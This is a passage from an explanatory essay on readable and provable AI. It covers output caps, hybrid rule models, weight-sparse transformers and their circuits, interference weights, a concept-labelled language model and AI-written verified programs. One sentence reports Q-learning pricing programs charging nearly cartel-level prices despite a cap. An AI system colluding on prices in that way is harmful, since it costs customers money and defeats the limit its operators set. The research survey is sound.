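Certificates avoid the compounding errors because a verifier has to check only one step, from every state in the relevant region. If it overestimates the controller's next distance by 5%, it gets 0.525 times the old distance instead of 0.5. The distance still falls, so the proof holds for any number of steps. The proof for toy Pong similarly required checking only a single descent of the ball instead of an endless game.

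A suitable function was easy to find for two prices, but finding one can be very hard for a network that flies an aircraft, and a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Checking the third condition for a network is also a verification problem, with the same difficulties that other verification problems can have. When the loop includes a machine, the certificate also depends on a world model.

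The simplest remedy is a hard limit on a part's output. The bookseller's $200 cap would work just as well if an opaque network chose the price, much as the shop's £50 limit on refunds held whatever its language model did. One limit can also protect the rest of the loop. The table compares some repairs to the booksellers' rules, starting from $100:

| Change | What it guarantees | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
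| None | No limit in dollars | Prices pass $23 million after 52 rounds |
| bordeebook caps its price at $200 | Neither price exceeds $200 | bordeebook reaches the cap in the third round and stays there |
| profnath caps its price at $200 | profnath stays at or below $200 and bordeebook below $255 | Prices settle at $200 and $254.12 |
| bordeebook lowers its factor to 1.001 | Neither price exceeds $100 | Prices fall by about 0.07% a round |

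None of these makes the prices sensible. With a cap, they climb to the limit and stay there, even if nobody would pay $200 for the book. The Q-learning programs also had a maximum price, and they still charged nearly as much as a cartel. With the lower factor, the product of the two factors is below 1, so the prices fall towards zero and each seller would eventually want a minimum price too.

The repairs also differ in whether they have to be redone when the market changes. Eisen pointed out that even stranger things could happen with more than two sellers. If a third seller joined and the others began to follow its prices, someone would have to recalculate the product of the factors, but a seller's cap on its own price would hold no matter who joined.

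## What readable structure costs in capability

Putting a hard limit on a part's output reduces capability only a little, because the part itself can stay opaque. Making the part readable can lower accuracy, require more computing power, or both, and the size of these effects varies greatly from task to task.

### Tables of data

Readable models compete best on tabular data, such as patient records or credit histories. Rudin's Rashomon argument is that noise in such data usually leaves room for a simple model that predicts about as well as a complicated one. But Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* that readable models may do worse in complex settings. They study a compromise, the hybrid model, which uses readable rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest.

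Their example predicts whether someone will commit another crime:

- No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: no.
- More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: yes.
- One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: no.
- Anyone else: use the answer of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

A reader can prove that this model never predicts a new crime for anyone aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes. The rules give no bound for a 22-year-old with two prior crimes, because that case goes to the forest.

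The loss of accuracy depends on what share of cases the rules handle and how much worse they do on those cases than the forest would. Suppose the rules handle 60% of cases and are right on 66% of them, while the forest would have been right on 68%. The hybrid loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points overall. A test on 1,000 cases could easily miss a loss that small.

The average also doesn't show who gets a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four ways of building hybrids on three datasets. When the rules and the opaque model each handled a good share of the cases, the rules often covered some demographic groups much more than others. For some individuals the choice between the two was close to arbitrary, since equally accurate hybrids differed in where they sent them. Requiring similar coverage for each group reduced the gap between groups with little effect on accuracy.

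### Training a network with few connections

Language is a harder case, because no short list of rules comes close to matching what a large network can do. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit affects only a few others. An ordinary network, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero, is called *dense*.

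Each round of training works as follows:

1. Calculate how every weight should change to reduce the network's errors, including the weights that are currently zero.
2. Make those changes.
3. In each matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, choosing the largest in size, and reset the others to zero.

The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and shrinks during training. A connection removed early can return if its weight grows enough in a single round. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

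Gao and colleagues then looked for the **circuit** behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the small part of the network that does the task. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens (words or pieces of code). The method can switch off any node, which is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to, by freezing it at its average value. An algorithm then searches for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

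The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the network's performance on the task, so the network depended on them.

### Two circuits, step by step

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. One sparse network handles this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

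1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention step in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
3. The copied signal raises the score of a double mark if it is positive and of a single mark if it is negative.

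The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 may matter on other text, so the explanation covers only what those components do on this task.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. This circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, in which case the network should close it with two brackets instead of one. It produces a signal at every opening bracket and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the network should treat a long nested list like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the network did start to close nested lists with a single bracket. Longer lists caused the same error in dense networks of similar ability.

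The researchers worked out a weakness from the circuit's parts and then confirmed it on the whole network, which is better evidence for readable structure than the size of the circuits. But each circuit they interpreted took a researcher roughly a day, and they picked tasks that looked simple.

### The price of sparse training

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips multiply full matrices efficiently, but scattered zeros save them little work. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost", accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean.

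Readable networks are also hard to scale. Making a network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its capability and its readability. But the researchers did not manage to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable networks as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but they don't expect the method to produce a readable version of the most capable models.

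They also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on a different task. Bridges might let people study one narrow behaviour of a dense model without having to train a sparse model that does everything the dense one does.

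### When the circuit isn't what the network does

A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on networks trained on simple stories and again usually found smaller circuits in sparse networks. Drori then invented a nonsense task that the network had no reason to have learned, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Switching off nodes still produced a "circuit" of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the corresponding sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

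In another test, the network was given sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to add "him", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this rule fails when both names have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

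Switching off nodes creates a new network, the circuit, and the search selects circuits that do the task, whether or not they work as the original network did. A bound proved for the circuit therefore needn't hold for the original. Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training, but acknowledges that part of it may come from setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The objection doesn't apply to Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists, because they tested it on the full network.

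### Describing one weight at a time

If a network's weights are readable, we should be able to describe them without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, and a program kept the best. One weight, for instance, mattered mostly near verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

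To pass, a rule had to work on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text.

| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 9.6% |
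| Drori's dense network | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense network | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still lack a reliable description. A description also covers only when a weight matters. Predicting the output requires knowing what the weight does in those cases too.

### Making a trained network sparser

Starting with an already trained dense network would take much less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and W is approximately the sum of these units.

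They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Small errors in each matrix built up, and the loss on new text was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a network with equally many nonzero weights that was trained to be sparse from the start. The whole process used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training. They replaced only one matrix in the far larger Qwen3.5-27B, so the effect on capability of applying the method to a whole model of that size is unknown.

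The new network only approximates the old one, which is Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models afterwards. The objection no longer applies if people use the new network instead of the old one, but then they have to accept whatever ability it has lost. Yan and colleagues also warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

Ordinary networks may need less rebuilding than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that circuits built from a dense language model's own neurons are as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split internal values into more readable features.

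### Connections with no function

Some connections in a trained network have no useful function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Tokens and features in this model affect each other through a shared list of 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate the direct effect of each token or feature on every other, which gave about 331 million "virtual" weights.

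Turner and colleagues give the example of the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the piece "IN", the correct next piece is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The network has far more connections to store than 256 numbers can represent separately, so storing the useful ones also creates unintended ones. They call these **interference weights**. Other parts of the network usually outweigh them.

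Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07, but still left about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights, 17 times as many as the network had parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparse description would need different units, not just better ways of choosing which weights to remove.

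Interference weights matter more for bounds than for prediction. Predictions about ordinary text can ignore a connection that never matters there, but a bound on every possible input has to include it, because an unusual input might activate it when nothing else outweighs it. Removing such weights therefore makes a network easier to read, but a proof about the smaller network doesn't cover the original.

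### A language model with labelled concepts

Guide Labs added one readable stage near the end of a large model rather than trying to make every weight readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They first used language models to build a library of 33,732 labels for concepts such as topics and tones, and to tag the training text with them. They then trained Steerling to fill in hidden tokens and recognise the labelled concepts at the same time.

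An ordinary transformer turns its last list of internal numbers, h, directly into a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

- the labelled concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1 and its own fixed direction
- about 100,000 further concepts that training discovers and nobody has labelled
- a remainder, which is whatever the concepts miss.

A token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose a concept labelled "baking" adds 2.5 to the score of "oven" at full strength. At a strength of 0.8 it adds 2, so switching it off at this stage lowers the score by exactly 2.

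The three parts add up to h exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Training has to make the concepts useful, and Madsen and colleagues add several penalties for that purpose.

### What Steerling gives up

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on capability, since the models also differ in their data and training methods.

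For a cleaner test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller networks with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the stage reduces performance by the same small amount at every scale. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the concept stage made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest networks and about 4% in Steerling. That put the small networks at an unusual disadvantage, so the trend probably overstates how fast such models improve with scale. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by the best-fitting trend.

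One of their experiments measures the loss in capability more directly. They tried removing the remainder so that every prediction would have to go through the concepts, but the model's performance dropped so much that they kept the remainder.

### What the labels let a reader predict

For a given token, a reader can see how much each labelled concept added to its score and work out what changing a concept's strength at that stage would do. The labels don't show which concepts a new prompt will activate, because that depends on the billions of weights in the transformer before that stage. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

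The labels also cover less of each prediction than the concepts do. On average, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of the combined size of the three contributions. If the labelled concepts contributed 1 point, the unlabelled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share would be 87.5%, but the labels would explain only an eighth of the total.

A label does not fully describe its concept either. When a language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens matched its label, the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Training can also leak other information into a concept's strength, as it does in smaller concept bottleneck models. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender.

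This structure is less useful for bounding a token's score than for explaining it. Every concept's strength lies between 0 and 1, so adding up the positive contributions gives the most that all the concepts together could add to the score. But the remainder has no such limit, so this sum doesn't bound the score itself. Even without the remainder, a sum over about 135,000 concepts would probably give a bound too loose to use.

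### Letting an opaque model write the program

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed another way to avoid the loss of capability, in which an opaque model writes a program and a proof, and people use only the program. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this **vericoding** and says the proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

On a suitable task, a readable program can be more accurate than a neural network. One example is finding the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's 432-parameter network gets this right 95.3% of the time, and nobody can fully explain how it works. A short program can go through the list while keeping track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions, and an AI can prove that this program is right for lists of any length.

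Tegmark reported these success rates in November 2025:

| Task for the AI | Language | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove that an existing program meets its specification | Not stated | 96%, up from 68% a year earlier |
| Write the program and the proof | Dafny | 82% |
| Write the program and the proof | Rust | 44% |
| Write the program and the proof | Lean | 27% |

Dafny passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, while a proof in Lean has to spell out much more, which probably explains part of the gap. Anyone who relies on a Dafny proof therefore has to trust the solver, which is far longer than 300 lines.

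These vericoding success rates are for the AI of 2025, and Tegmark expected them to improve soon. By October 2026, OpenAI's AI could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, but that proof doesn't show how often AI would now succeed at vericoding.

It also had a clearer starting point, because computer scientists had agreed on how to state the hypothesis long before anyone refuted it. Software often has no agreed specification, and a proof can't correct a bad one. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

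### Which tasks can become programs

Tegmark compares the approach to asking an expert to write software for flying a rocket instead of having the expert fly it. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into programs. Progress in formal proof makes this more plausible for some tasks, but the approach also requires a precise definition of success and a program of manageable size that can do the task.

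| Task | Can people state success exactly? | What a proved program could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort records or calculate a tax bill | Yes, once the rules are settled | The whole task |
| Plan a drone's route around no-fly zones | Yes, for a given map | Check every route, even if a network plans it |
| Configure computers, as XCON did | Yes, but with thousands of changing rules | The whole task, though people might not be able to read it all |
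| Recognise a chair in a photograph | No | Limit what happens after the network answers |
| Give someone good advice | No | Enforce a few narrow rules, such as a limit on length |

The last two tasks are hard to treat this way, for different reasons. People agree fairly well about which photographs contain a chair, but nobody can define a chair in terms of pixels. A more capable AI might find a definition, but people would still have to check it against photographs. With advice, people often disagree about what counts as good.

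Many useful jobs contain both kinds of task. Tegmark's group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal. A proof could cover how the app handles messages, but not whether a message is true. In the shop that uses a language model to read complaint letters, code proved correct could calculate each refund, enforce the £50 limit and record the payment. The language model would still have to decide whether a letter describes a broken kettle or a customer who changed their mind.
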